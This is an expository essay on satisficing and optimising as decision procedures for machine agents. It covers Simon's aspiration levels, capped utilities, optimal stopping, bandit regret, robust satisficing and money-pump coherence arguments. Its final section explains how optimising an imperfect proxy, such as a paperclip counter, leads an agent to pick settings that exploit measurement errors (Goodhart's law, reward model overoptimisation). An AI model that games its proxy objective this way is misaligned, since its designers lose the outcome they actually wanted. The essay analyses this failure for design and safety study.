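# Satisficing and optimising as decision procedures for machine agents, and the values behind the choice

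## What does it mean for a machine to satisfice or to optimise?

A machine agent is a program that chooses among actions to achieve a goal. A chess engine picks moves, a booking assistant picks flights, and a factory controller picks a machine's speed. An agent optimises, or maximises, when it chooses the option that scores highest on some measure. It satisfices when it chooses an option that reaches a threshold, whether or not a better one exists. Herbert Simon, the American economist and political scientist who coined the word "satisfice", called this threshold the aspiration level.

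Writers on machine agents use both words loosely. "Satisficing" covers at least three designs, and these behave very differently once chance enters the picture.

### The parts of a choice

In one example, an agent runs a paperclip machine in an office, and the owner needs nine clips for nine bundles of paper. The agent can stop the machine early, which yields five clips. It can also run the machine slowly, which always yields nine, or fast, which yields ten clips nine times out of ten but otherwise jams the machine and yields none.

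Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, set out the elements of such a choice. There is a set of options, and each option *a* may lead to one or more outcomes *s*. A utility function V(s) (Simon wrote "pay-off") attaches a number to each outcome according to how much it is worth, and P_a(s) is the probability that outcome *s* follows if the agent chooses *a*. The expected utility of an option is the average of these values, each weighted by its probability:

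E[V | a] = Σ P_a(s) · V(s), summed over all outcomes *s* that may follow from *a*.

If each clip is worth one unit, the slow run has an expected utility of 9. So does the fast run, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, although it never produces nine clips.

The usual optimiser picks the option with the highest expected utility, but other maximising rules exist. Under the max-min rule, which Simon also listed, the agent compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is best. It would then choose the slow run, because the worst outcome there is nine clips and the worst outcome of the alternative is none. Calling an agent an optimiser therefore conveys little without saying what it optimises.

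A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent should do in each situation it may meet. For example, a policy might be to run slowly while the counter shows fewer than nine, stop at nine, and call a person if the wire jams. One can compute the expected utility of following a policy just as one can for a single action.

The owner wants nine bundles of paper that hold together. This is the true objective, but the agent cannot observe it. The agent has only a counter, which registers bent clips as readily as good ones and would also register a finger passing the sensor. The count is the proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that the designers give the agent. Satisficing and optimising agents both work on the proxy, so reaching a threshold of nine on the counter does not guarantee nine usable clips.

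### The problem that Simon was solving

Simon came to satisficing from public administration. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he recalled a 1934–35 field study in Milwaukee, where the school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds together. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on what the recreation programme was for, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to divide money between upkeep and play supervision. According to his economics books, they should have compared the return on an extra dollar in each use and balanced the two, but nobody could measure those returns. They also disagreed about what a playground was. The public works administrator saw it as a green space in a grey city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance.

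Each of them instead adopted a smaller goal that he could connect with actions. Simon counted this among the standard ways to make an unmanageable decision manageable. People replace an abstract goal with a tangible one whose achievement they can observe and measure. A machine agent's proxy objective closely resembles such a goal. Simon noted that the smaller goal a person adopts is not uniquely determined, and that self-interest can influence the choice.

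His book *Administrative Behavior* (1947) examined such cases and contrasted them with the textbook model of rational choice. In that model, the decision maker knows every option, can work out the consequences of each, is certain how to value them now and in the future, and can compare them all on one consistent scale. Simon argued that real decision makers lack this knowledge and computing power, but the book offered no positive mechanism to replace the model. Simon later conceded that it had largely described bounded rationality as whatever fell short of omniscience. The word "satisfice" does not appear in the first edition.

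Simon described the mechanism in two papers. In the 1955 paper, he proposed that a decision maker may sort outcomes into just two groups, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The decision maker then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory and, if options come up one at a time, takes the first that qualifies. For example, a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable can take the first offer of at least that much. This suits the sale because offers arrive in sequence and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next. A chess player can also use the procedure, since the player needs only a good move, not the best one. Simon tried it on two middle-game positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each side, allow about 10^24 legal variations, and by his own rough estimate he cut the number of lines to examine to fewer than 100 in each position. The size of this reduction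 explains the procedure's appeal.

Simon suggested that the aspiration level can change, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce, which also guards against an endless search. He introduced the word "satisfice" in the second paper, in 1956, where he claimed that organisms adapt well enough to satisfice but do not in general optimise.

"Bounded rationality" has since become the name of a large family of theories. The entry *Bounded Rationality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term for descriptive, normative and prescriptive accounts that depart from the assumptions of perfect rationality.

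Satisficing can itself involve optimising. In the 1978 lecture, Simon said that decision makers can satisfice either by finding the optimum for a simplified world or by finding a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. His example of the first was a firm that must plan production and stocks while future orders are uncertain. The full problem often requires more computation than anyone can carry out. But if all the cost functions are assumed to be quadratic, the best decision rule is linear and depends only on the expected values of future sales. The planner can then compute the optimum for the simplified firm, which is at best satisfactory for the real one. Simon held that neither way of satisficing is better in general.

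The same is true of any machine that optimises over a model of its surroundings. "Optimiser" describes how the machine treats the options and probabilities in its model. How well it does in the world also depends on the model.

Simon was concerned with agents that have limited knowledge and computing power. Some later interest in satisficing machines comes from the opposite worry, that an agent may be too powerful. Stuart Armstrong's widely linked post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) opens with the appeal of an agent that stops at some level of utility, unlike a maximiser, which tries to get as much utility as possible out of the universe. Satisficing, which Simon valued because it saves effort, thus became interesting as a way to limit what a powerful agent does. The same design may not serve both purposes, and the differences between designs matter more when the aim is to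 limit an agent.

### Three designs under one name

One design is a **stopping rule** for search. The agent examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches the threshold. This spares it further search, but its choice then depends on the order in which it examines the options. Simon observed that when several moves in chess force mate, the player generally plays whichever one he finds first, and an onlooker who has no theory of the order of search can hardly predict the move.

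Another is an **acceptance rule**, under which the agent accepts any option whose expected utility reaches the threshold. The agent may already know all its options, and it needs a further rule to choose among those it accepts. Armstrong worked mainly with this version. In his example, an agent with a target of nine paperclips has done enough once it is 90 per cent sure that it has built ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9.

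The remaining design is a **capped utility**, a utility function that is flat above some level. Each clip up to the ninth adds utility, and further clips add none. The agent maximises the expected value of this function, so it is an optimiser, and it satisfices only in the sense that it gains nothing from having more than nine clips.

A commenter on Armstrong's post found a gamble on which the acceptance rule and the capped utility give different results. Suppose the agent can also choose an option that produces 10^101 paperclips with probability 10^-100 and none otherwise. Let X be the number of paperclips and min(X, 9) the smaller of X and 9.

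| Option | E[X] | Acceptance rule, threshold 9 | E[min(X, 9)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop early: 5 clips for certain | 5 | rejects | 5 |
| Slow run: 9 clips for certain | 9 | accepts | 9 |
| Fast run: 90% chance of 10, otherwise 0 | 9 | accepts | 8.1 |
| Gamble: 10^-100 chance of 10^101, otherwise 0 | 10 | accepts | 9 × 10^-100 |

The gamble passes the acceptance rule because its expected number of clips is 10^-100 × 10^101 = 10, which is above the threshold, although the agent will almost certainly end up with nothing. In effect, the agent evaluates min(E[X], 9). It averages before applying the limit, so the enormous prize makes up for the tiny probability. The agent with a capped utility evaluates E[min(X, 9)]. It applies the limit to each outcome before averaging, so the prize of 10^101 clips counts as 9, the gamble is worth practically nothing, and the agent chooses the slow run. An agent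 that maximises the expected number of clips takes the gamble, since 10 is the highest figure in the E[X] column.

The choice made by an agent with a stopping rule depends on how it tests each option. If the test is a threshold on expected utility, the slow run, the fast run and the gamble all pass, and the agent takes whichever comes up first. If the agent applies Simon's 1955 test, which requires every possible outcome to be satisfactory, only the slow run passes. The gamble is therefore a problem for thresholds on expected utility but not for Simon's original procedure.

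The discussion under *Satisficers want to become maximisers* shows how easily people confuse the designs. One reader compared a certain 20 clips with a 90 per cent chance of an astronomical number and a 10 per cent chance of none, and assumed that a satisficer would definitely prefer the certain 20. That is right if the agent maximises its chance of reaching the target. Under the acceptance rule, as a reply pointed out, both options pass and the agent is indifferent until someone gives it a tie-breaker. Another reader argued that a satisficer is exactly equivalent to a maximiser whose utility is 1 when the target is met and 0 when it is not. This is true when each option has one certain outcome, but not when chance is involved. For that maximiser, the slow run scores 1 and the fast run 0.9, whereas under the acceptance rule the two are equally good.

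The all-or-nothing utility in that argument also leads to different choices from the capped one. Offered eight clips for certain or an even chance of nine or none, an agent with the capped utility takes the eight, because 8 is more than the expected 4.5. An agent with the all-or-nothing utility gambles, because eight clips are worth nothing to it. The designer therefore has to choose both the threshold and the shape of the utility function below it.

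A cap on utility does not make an agent stop either. If the counter is slightly unreliable, there is always some chance that the tray holds only eight clips, so one more check slightly raises the expected value. Armstrong's bounded-utility agent spends its time recounting the clips it already has. Under the acceptance rule, the agent has no such reason to continue once the expected number reaches nine.

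### How to choose and how to judge the choice

A decision procedure is the series of steps by which an agent arrives at a choice. A criterion of rightness, a term from moral philosophy, is the standard that makes an action right, whether or not the agent consults it when choosing. The owner of the paperclip machine may judge the agent by whether it does the best that anyone could have done with the wire, while the agent does no more than take the first setting that promises nine clips. There is no contradiction in this. A person can hold that the best outcome is what counts and still install a satisficing procedure, perhaps because the search for the best would use up the morning. (Moral philosophers put the same distinction to work on the question of how much good an agent must do.)

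Simon drew a similar line, describing the theories of management science and of actual decision making as being about "how to decide rather than theories of what to decide". He still thought that procedures could be criticised. In 1955 he had written that to ask whether one procedure is more rational than another, one usually has to construct a broader criterion that covers both as approximations. That criterion may well be an optimising one even where one of the procedures is not.

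Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, supply a worked case. They study an agent in a bandit task, where the agent picks again and again among actions that pay out with unknown probabilities. Their agent has an aspiration level S for the average reward and gives each action the score

(share of past trials spent on the action) × (average reward from it so far − S),

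and then takes the action with the highest score. Say that S is 0.6, that action A has taken up 80 of 100 trials with an average reward of 0.7, and that action B has taken up 20 with an average of 0.8. A scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B scores 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the agent stays with A, which is good enough and well tried. Raise S to 0.9 and neither action is good enough. A now scores −0.16 and B −0.02, and the agent turns to the action that it knows less well.

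Shinriki and colleagues nevertheless judge this satisficing procedure by an optimising standard, regret, which is the total shortfall in expected reward compared with always taking the best action. They chose it so that they could compare satisficing and optimising methods on one scale.

In the last step of the procedure, the agent takes the highest score, so it maximises its score while satisficing on reward. Calling it a maximiser or a satisficer therefore requires naming the measure. Shinriki and colleagues point out that if the threshold S lies between the expected rewards of the best and second-best actions, only the best action is good enough, and satisficing becomes equivalent to optimising.

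### Trained by optimisation, or an optimiser

Developers commonly train learning agents with an optimising algorithm, which adjusts the agent's internal numbers step by step so that its behaviour earns a higher score. Whether the finished agent also optimises depends on what happens inside it when it chooses.

Suppose developers train the paperclip controller on thousands of simulated days and reward it for every clip counted. The result may be only a set of habits, such as running fast on thick wire, running slowly on thin wire and stopping at the red light. This controller doesn't compare options or compute expected utility when it acts. If someone fits the machine with a new lever that doubles the output, the controller may well leave it alone, since nothing in training connected the lever with a response. An agent that optimised the count and had the lever in its model would pull it.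 Training can also produce such an agent, if looking ahead and comparing options leads to high scores.

For the same reason, a capped reward in training does not by itself produce an agent that stops at nine. If clips beyond the ninth bring neither reward nor penalty, a controller that always makes twelve scores the same as one that makes nine, so the training algorithm does not favour either. A designer who wants the machine to stop has to penalise the extra clips or build the stop into the procedure, and then test the finished agent in situations where satisficing and optimising would lead to different actions.

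## When is good enough the better rule for choosing?

Searching for a better option takes time and other resources, so a sensible optimiser will often stop at one that is merely good enough. Some economists conclude that satisficing is only optimising that takes the resources used in searching into account, and so that Simon's procedure adds nothing to the ordinary theory. Callebaut, in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, observes that proponents of optimisation often dismiss bounded rationality out of hand, and that people often confuse it with the narrower idea of satisficing. The economists' claim is exactly right about one classic search problem, which also shows how much an agent must know before the claim applies to it.

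### Search with known odds and costs

Simon's house seller took the first offer above a fixed sum. Suppose the seller also knows that offers arrive one at a time and independently, and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is the highest price anyone would pay. Each offer costs 0.02 to obtain. Ferguson, in *Chapter 4. Applications. Markov Models*, derives the policy with the highest expected return.

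Say that the seller has an offer of v. One more look beats it with probability 1 − v, and a better offer is on average (1 − v)/2 higher. The expected gain from looking again is therefore (1 − v)²/2. This gain equals the cost c of a look when

(1 − v)²/2 = c, which gives v = 1 − √(2c).

With c = 0.02 the threshold is 0.8. One offer in five reaches it, so the seller looks at five offers on average and spends 0.10 doing so. The accepted offer lies between 0.8 and 1 and averages 0.9, which leaves a net value of 0.8. The net value equals the threshold because a seller who turns down an offer is back at the start, where the search is worth 0.8. An offer is therefore worth taking exactly when it is at least as good as starting again. Ferguson shows that the same rule is best even if rejected offers stay open.

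Dean's *Bounded Rationality Lecture 1* derives a rule of this kind for a menu of limited length. The best threshold falls when looking costs more and generally rises when the items vary more in value. It does not depend on the length of the menu.

The best policy in this problem is a stopping rule with a threshold of 0.8, so someone who watched only the sales could not tell an optimiser from a satisficer who happened to choose the same threshold. A satisficer with any other threshold does worse, by an amount that can be calculated from the same assumptions. With a threshold of s, the seller needs 1/(1 − s) looks on average and accepts an average offer of (1 + s)/2.

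| Threshold | Average number of looks | Average accepted offer | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | −1.005 |

In this example, aiming too low costs little, while a seller who holds out for something close to the best can spend more than the house is worth. According to *Sequential Search with Recall*, earlier experiments found that people do use threshold rules in such tasks, and typically set the threshold below the optimum.

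People also adjust their thresholds in ways the optimal rule does not explain. Dean describes experiments in which people chose among 10, 20 or 40 sums written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four", and received the value of the sum they picked. They mostly searched one item at a time and stopped when they found one that was good enough. Harder sums lowered the estimated threshold, as the theory predicts. But for the easier sums, the threshold rose from 9.54 with ten options to 15.54 with forty, although the theory predicts no change. These people satisficed, but they evidently did not set their thresholds by solving the search problem first.

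### Where the threshold comes from

An optimiser and a satisficer may stop at the same offer but need different information to do so. According to Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, the satisficer stops because it believes the option in hand is good enough, while the optimiser stops because it believes the chance of finding something better, multiplied by what the better option would be worth, no longer justifies the time and resources that further search would take. The optimiser therefore needs to know the odds of finding something better.

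Wrong odds can do a lot of damage. If the seller computes the threshold of 0.8 as above, but the market has weakened and no offer now exceeds 0.75, the seller will go on paying 0.02 a look for ever. A seller who treats the odds as uncertain can revise them as offers come in, although the mathematics is then much harder. *Optimal Strategies for Selling an Asset* investigates when the familiar properties of the best policy still hold when the seller learns in this way. *Optimal Stopping of a Random Sequence with Unknown Distribution* notes that researchers have studied stopping problems with partial information far less than those with full information. Some special cases are encouraging, such as normally distributed offers with unknown mean and variance, for which one known rule does about as well in the long run as the best rule for a seller who knows both.

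Calculating takes time. Finding the threshold of 0.8 took a line of algebra, but an agent booking travel for forty people, with prices that change by the hour, might spend longer computing the best stopping point than it would save by using it. An optimiser should then decide how long to calculate, but deciding that takes another calculation, which also takes time, and so on without end. Dean lists this "regress issue" among the disadvantages of modelling bounded rationality as optimising under constraints.

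Theorists disagree about how much the regress undermines optimising. Mongin (2000), in *Does optimization imply rationality?*, sees it as a significant argument that an agent can optimise without being rational. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, is more favourable to optimising. He continues the regress beyond every finite level and arrives at a model of everything the agent perceives as an option, including each way of thinking further about its options. In that model the agent must choose what it perceives as best, so a theorist may consistently describe an agent of limited rationality as using the "optimal" procedure, though this does not give a machine a way to find that procedure before a deadline.

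Computer scientists have a more practical answer, which is to let someone other than the agent do the optimising. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from a machine M of limited speed and memory and an environment E. Each program l that can run on M will achieve some expected utility V(l, M, E) in that environment. A program is bounded optimal if no other program for the same machine achieves more:

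l* = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over all programs l that run on M.

The maximum is taken over programs, so the best program need not optimise when it chooses its actions. If the paperclip controller has 50 milliseconds to pick a setting before the next length of wire arrives, a program that compares all thousand settings in 400 milliseconds will miss every deadline. A program that takes the first adequate setting in 20 milliseconds may be the best that the machine can run, in which case a designer who optimises over programs will choose a controller that satisfices.

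Bounded optimality moves the regress from the agent to the designer, who has more time but not unlimited time. The designer also has to know the environment well enough to say which program does best in it. For this reason, Russell and Subramanian partly relax the standard, and their "asymptotic" version is itself a notion of good enough. It accepts a program that would match the best one on hard enough problems if it ran on a machine faster by some constant factor.

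Shlomo Zilberstein's *Satisficing and Bounded Optimality* (1998) connects this work with Simon's idea. Much of Zilberstein's research concerns anytime algorithms, which can give an answer whenever they are interrupted and improve it if left to run. A separate monitor stops the algorithm once the expected improvement no longer justifies the delay. This is the house seller's rule, with computing time in place of advertising. The designer can work out the monitor's rule in advance from records of how quickly the algorithm improves.

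The economists' claim holds where someone, perhaps the designer, knows the odds and the costs and has the resources to do the calculation. Where nobody can do it, the threshold has to come from habit, need or trial and error, and calling the agent an optimiser does not explain how it chooses.

### When the agent has to learn the payoffs

Bandit tasks allow a sharper comparison, because the agent starts out ignorant of the payoffs and pays in regret for everything it learns.

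An agent that wants the best action can never completely stop checking the alternatives. Its favoured action may have done well by luck, and a neglected one badly, so it has to retry the others occasionally. Lai and Robbins proved that, for any method that performs well across such tasks, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trials. An agent that only needs an average reward of 0.6 has less to check. Once it is confident that an action meets that target, it need not find out whether another averages 0.65 or 0.9.

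Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems*, show that satisficing can keep an agent's total regret below a fixed limit however long the task lasts. Their agent accepts an action that is good enough with probability at least 1 − δ, and the result holds for any δ above zero. If δ is zero, total regret grows logarithmically with the length of the task.

Reverdy and colleagues, like most later writers on the subject, count as regret only shortfalls from what the agent regards as satisfactory. Suppose an agent with a target of 0.6 settles on an action that yields 0.7 while another yields 0.9. Its satisficing regret is zero, but its ordinary regret grows by 0.2 on every trial, reaching 200 after a thousand trials. A finite satisficing regret is therefore reassuring only to someone who cares little about how far rewards exceed the target.

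Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, achieve finite satisficing regret with a method called SELECT. The agent first runs an optimiser, an ordinary learning algorithm, for a while and draws one action at random from those the algorithm tried. It repeats that action a set number of times, then continues with it until a cautious estimate of its average payoff falls below the target, at which point it starts a new round. The limit on regret is roughly inversely proportional to the gap between the target and the best payoff, so it is about ten times lower for a target 0.1 below the best payoff than for one 0.01 below it. If no action meets the target, the method still has the ordinary regret guarantee of the algorithm inside it.

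A modest target can improve reliability as well as speed. SELECT sometimes has very bad runs, which its average performance can hide. A modified version, SELECT-LITE, makes large losses very unlikely while keeping expected satisficing regret constant. No method can do the same for ordinary regret, because earlier work showed that any method whose expected regret grows only logarithmically has a substantial risk of very large losses.

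Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, make the stronger claim that regret is finite by the ordinary measure. They use risk-sensitive satisficing, the scoring rule that Shinriki and colleagues later reinterpreted, and assume that payoffs are 0 or 1 with fixed probabilities. They prove that if at least one action beats the target, the agent eventually chooses only such actions. They also prove that if the target lies halfway between the best and second-best payoffs, total regret never exceeds a fixed limit.

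The second result requires knowledge that an agent seldom has. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call having such a target "a type of 'cheating'", and they acknowledge in a footnote that the proof relies on approximations, so the limit may not be exact, though their simulations stayed within it. The limit also depends heavily on how close the two best actions are. Their formula gives a limit of about 50 rewards when the two actions give a reward with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, and about 500 when the probabilities are 0.501 and 0.499. In simulations with a hundred actions, the rule had lower regret than several standard methods, but unlike the best-known of them, it had been given the target.

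The method works badly when the target is out of reach. Each time the agent takes an action, that action's score (before division by the number of trials) changes on average by its expected payoff minus the target. If the target exceeds every action's expected payoff, the score of whichever action the agent takes falls on average until another action's score is higher, so the agent keeps switching between actions indefinitely. Shinriki and colleagues set the target at 1.0 for eight actions whose payoff probabilities they drew at random, and regret grew linearly. In a second version, the agent lowered its target based on the evidence, and its regret was much smaller. It also beat a rival satisficing method with the same excessive target. These results come from simulations of one kind of task, and the proof of finite regret does not apply to a moving target.

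Satisficing is also vulnerable to changing payoffs. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and Xie, 2026) considers payoffs that stay fixed for a time and then jump. An agent that knows when the jumps occur can restart after each one and keep its regret to a constant per jump. Without that knowledge, even a single jump makes the best achievable satisficing regret grow with the logarithm of the number of trials.

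Roughly, this is because the agent needs something like an alarm that tells it to resume its search. A sensitive alarm sometimes goes off by mistake, which leads to some poor choices each time, while a less sensitive one reacts late when a good action has turned bad. The longer the task, the less sensitive the alarm has to be. Regret is again constant in one special case, where some action is satisfactory throughout and no satisfactory action ever becomes unsatisfactory.

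Satisficing still has an advantage in tasks that are short or fairly stable. In *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing*, Minami, Kono and Takahashi (2021) extended the risk-sensitive rule to tasks where payoffs depend on observable features, such as a web visitor's age. The extended rule needed fewer exploratory choices and less computing time than the optimising methods they compared it with, though its performance again depended on the target. They mention clinical trials as a suitable use, since the number of patients is limited and every exploratory choice affects one of them.

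### When the estimates may be far off

Sometimes an agent has neither odds nor the chance to learn them by repetition. Barry Schwartz, Yakov Ben-Haim and Clifford Dacso (2011), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, recommend **robust satisficing** for such cases. The agent sets a target and picks the option that would still meet it under the widest range of errors in its estimates. The idea comes from Ben-Haim's info-gap decision theory, which defines the robustness of an option *a* for a target *r* as

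the largest error h such that *a* yields at least *r* in every case within h of the best estimate.

Suppose the paperclip machine receives an unfamiliar wire. The engineer's best guess at its stiffness implies 14 clips from a fast run and 11 from a slow one. For each percentage point by which the guess is wrong, the fast run may lose one clip and the slow run a quarter of a clip. If the owner needs nine clips, the fast run tolerates an error of up to 5 per cent and the slow run up to 8 per cent, so the robust satisficer runs slowly. An agent that maximised output on the best guess would run fast. If the owner needs twelve clips, the slow run falls short even when the guess is right, so the robust satisficer also runs fast. Its preferred speed changes at a target of ten, where both runs tolerate an error of up to 4 per cent.

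Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, has argued in several papers, including *A Bird's View of Info-Gap Decision Theory* (2010), that this method is the max-min rule under a new name. The rule can be applied to pairs made up of an option and an error size h. In each case within h of the best estimate, a pair scores h if the option meets the target and zero if it fails. Choosing the pair with the highest worst-case score gives the robust satisficer's choice. His other objection, which is more damaging in practice, is that the method works outwards from the best estimate, so it examines only the neighbourhood of a guess that may be nowhere near the truth if the uncertainty is severe. For example, a third setting might fail in a narrow band 3 per cent from the guess but work for every other stiffness the wire could have. Its robustness would be only 3 per cent, so it would rank below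 the slow run even if the slow run failed over most of the possible range.

Ben-Haim's defence is that the two methods require different knowledge. Someone using the max-min rule in the ordinary way has to say how bad things can get, while the robust satisficer has to say how much is enough. The owner of the machine knows that she needs nine clips but has no idea how wrong the data sheet might be, so she can answer the second question but not the first. Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, and the robust satisficer does optimise robustness. Ben-Haim's point still applies when a designer's estimate is rough but in the right region. When the estimate is little better than a guess, the designer would do better to test each option across the whole range of conditions the machine might meet.

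(In all of this the target concerns what the owner actually wants. Errors in the objective, such as a counter that registers bent clips, are a separate trouble.)

### Does coherence require maximising?

Another argument against satisficing, independent of search costs, rests on the axioms that decision theorists use to define coherent preferences. One axiom is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The usual defence of the axioms is the **money pump**. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee to swap B for A, another to swap A for C and a third to swap C for B. It then has B again but has lost three fees, and the trader can repeat the cycle. An agent that satisfies all the standard axioms chooses as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. Many writers on AI have inferred from this that a capable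 agent will be a maximiser, because any other agent would lose resources to whoever offered it the right trades.

A satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips seems open to something similar. Suppose it holds twelve clips, is indifferent among all acceptable options, and takes any acceptable swap. A trader offers eleven clips for the twelve, then ten for the eleven, then nine for the ten. The agent accepts each offer but refuses when the trader offers eight. It has lost three clips and can lose no more this way, whereas an agent with circular preferences can lose everything it has.

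The agent has lost something only if it values the clips it gave away. If clips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to it, its preferences are those of the capped utility function and satisfy every axiom. The owner may be annoyed, but the fault then lies in the utility function she chose.

A satisficer that does rank twelve clips above nine can also be consistent. Dean points out that a satisficer with a fixed order of search obeys the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids choosing A over B on one occasion and B over A on another. Such an agent behaves as if it maximised a different ranking, with the acceptable options at the top in the order it examines them and the unacceptable ones below in order of value. It can therefore be coherent in this sense without maximising the number of clips. But if the order of search varies, almost any pattern of choices is compatible with satisficing.

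Chance makes matters worse for an agent that follows the acceptance rule with a threshold of nine and takes the best option on offer when nothing is acceptable. It holds a ticket that pays ten clips if a coin lands heads and one if it lands tails, an average of 5.5. A trader offers a ticket that pays twelve for heads and nothing for tails, an average of 6. Neither average reaches nine, so the agent swaps for the higher one. If the coin lands heads, the trader offers nine clips for the twelve, and the agent, now indifferent, agrees. It ends with nine clips for heads or none for tails, which either way is one fewer than if it had kept the first ticket. An agent with the capped utility never makes the first swap, because it values the first ticket at (9 + 1)/2 = 5 and the second at only 4.5.

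This exploit is real, but an agent can prevent it without becoming a maximiser. The money-pump argument depends on the claim that an agent must either act as an expected-utility maximiser or be liable to choose a course that is worse by its own standards. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows this. His main example is an agent with gaps in its preferences, which neither prefers one option to another nor is indifferent between them. It can protect itself by never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. The same policy protects the satisficer that ranks twelve clips above nine. When the coin has landed heads, the ticket it gave up would have paid ten. It ranks nine below ten, so it refuses the nine and keeps the twelve. The drawback is that the agent has to remember what it declined, and its choices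 come to depend on its past as well as on the options before it.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales examines the AI version of the argument, which holds that advanced systems will avoid exploitation and so will act as if maximising expected utility. He concludes that it fails. An agent can be exploitable in principle without ever being exploited. A trader has to know of the flaw and offer the right swaps in the right order, and the agent must fail to see where they lead. An agent that buys and sells on an open market might meet several such traders in a day, while one in a workshop may never meet any.

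Nor is it settled that every violation of the axioms is irrational. Mongin discusses circular choices that a person could rationally defend, and takes them as evidence that rationality does not imply optimisation, though he regards the evidence as showing no more than that. Defenders of money pumps can still say that an agent able to foresee a sure loss has reason to avoid it. This is true, but the loss gives the agent a reason to repair the particular pattern of choice that causes it. (Whether a satisficer would go further and rewrite itself as a maximiser is a different matter.)

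The repair for the paperclip agent is a tie-breaker that forbids swapping what it holds for fewer clips. With this rule, the agent keeps its twelve clips in the first example and refuses the last trade in the second, but it still stops searching when it has found nine.

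## What goes wrong when an agent optimises an imperfect objective?

When the paperclip agent searches more settings for a high count, it also finds more of its counter's mistakes. If it tries three speeds and keeps the one with the highest count, the bent clips that the counter lets through hardly matter. But if it tries ten thousand combinations of speed, wire tension and feed angle, a few may produce scrap that trips the sensor twice per piece, and the agent will pick one of those.

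Economists know this as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in 1975 when writing about British monetary policy. The common wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is the basis of the main safety argument against hard optimisation, which is that the more powerful the optimiser, the further its choices will drift from what its designers wanted. This is too strong as a general claim, because some kinds of error in the objective only reduce the benefit of a search.

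### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that each option has a true value V, and that the agent sees only a score U = V + X, where X is an error. Let V and X be independent, each following the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). A high score is then as likely to owe its height to the error as to the value, so on average half of it is real. An option that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general formula, which for means of zero reads

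E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the error has four times the variance of the value, a score of 3 is worth only 0.6.

An agent that takes its scores at face value will overestimate the value of its choices in this world, but searching more options never lowers the value it can expect. The best-scoring option has an expected true value of 1.09 when chosen from 10 options, 1.77 from 100, 2.29 from 1,000 and 2.72 from 10,000. A satisficer that accepts at random any option scoring at least 1 can expect 0.92. Stopping early saves search effort but otherwise gains the owner nothing here.

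The result changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as the size of the error grows. Financial returns have heavy tails, unlike human height. The table compares normal errors with errors from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has far more extreme values. The true value is still normally distributed in both cases.

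| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.13 |

With normal errors, a score of 30 would never occur in practice. With heavy-tailed errors it can occur, but almost always because the error is enormous, since a normal distribution all but rules out an enormous true value. The score is therefore nearly all error and gives almost no information about the true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this holds generally when the error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail. As the required score rises, the expected true value falls back to the average for all options. If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and the true value has no upper bound, the expected true value instead grows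 without limit.

Falling back to the average means that the agent does no better than if it had picked at random. That is a waste of a search, though not yet a disaster. The proof also applies to satisficing. It concerns an agent that picks at random among all options scoring above a threshold, and Kwa and colleagues remark that this could describe a satisficer. With heavy-tailed errors, a satisficer with a very high threshold therefore ends up where the optimiser does. It does better only if someone has set the threshold in the range where scores still carry information, roughly 3 to 5 in the table. (How an agent can act on a target is the subject of a later section.)

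Light tails are no protection if the size of the error depends on the value. Kwa and colleagues imagine a measure that reads very good and very bad options exactly but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on mediocre ones, whose true value lies between −1 and 1. To score 10, a mediocre option needs an error of about 9, or four and a half standard deviations. An option that the measure reads exactly needs a true value ten standard deviations above the mean. Almost every very high score therefore belongs to a mediocre option, and harder selection cannot push the expected true value past 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but the options just below 1 need the smallest errors, which makes it 1.)

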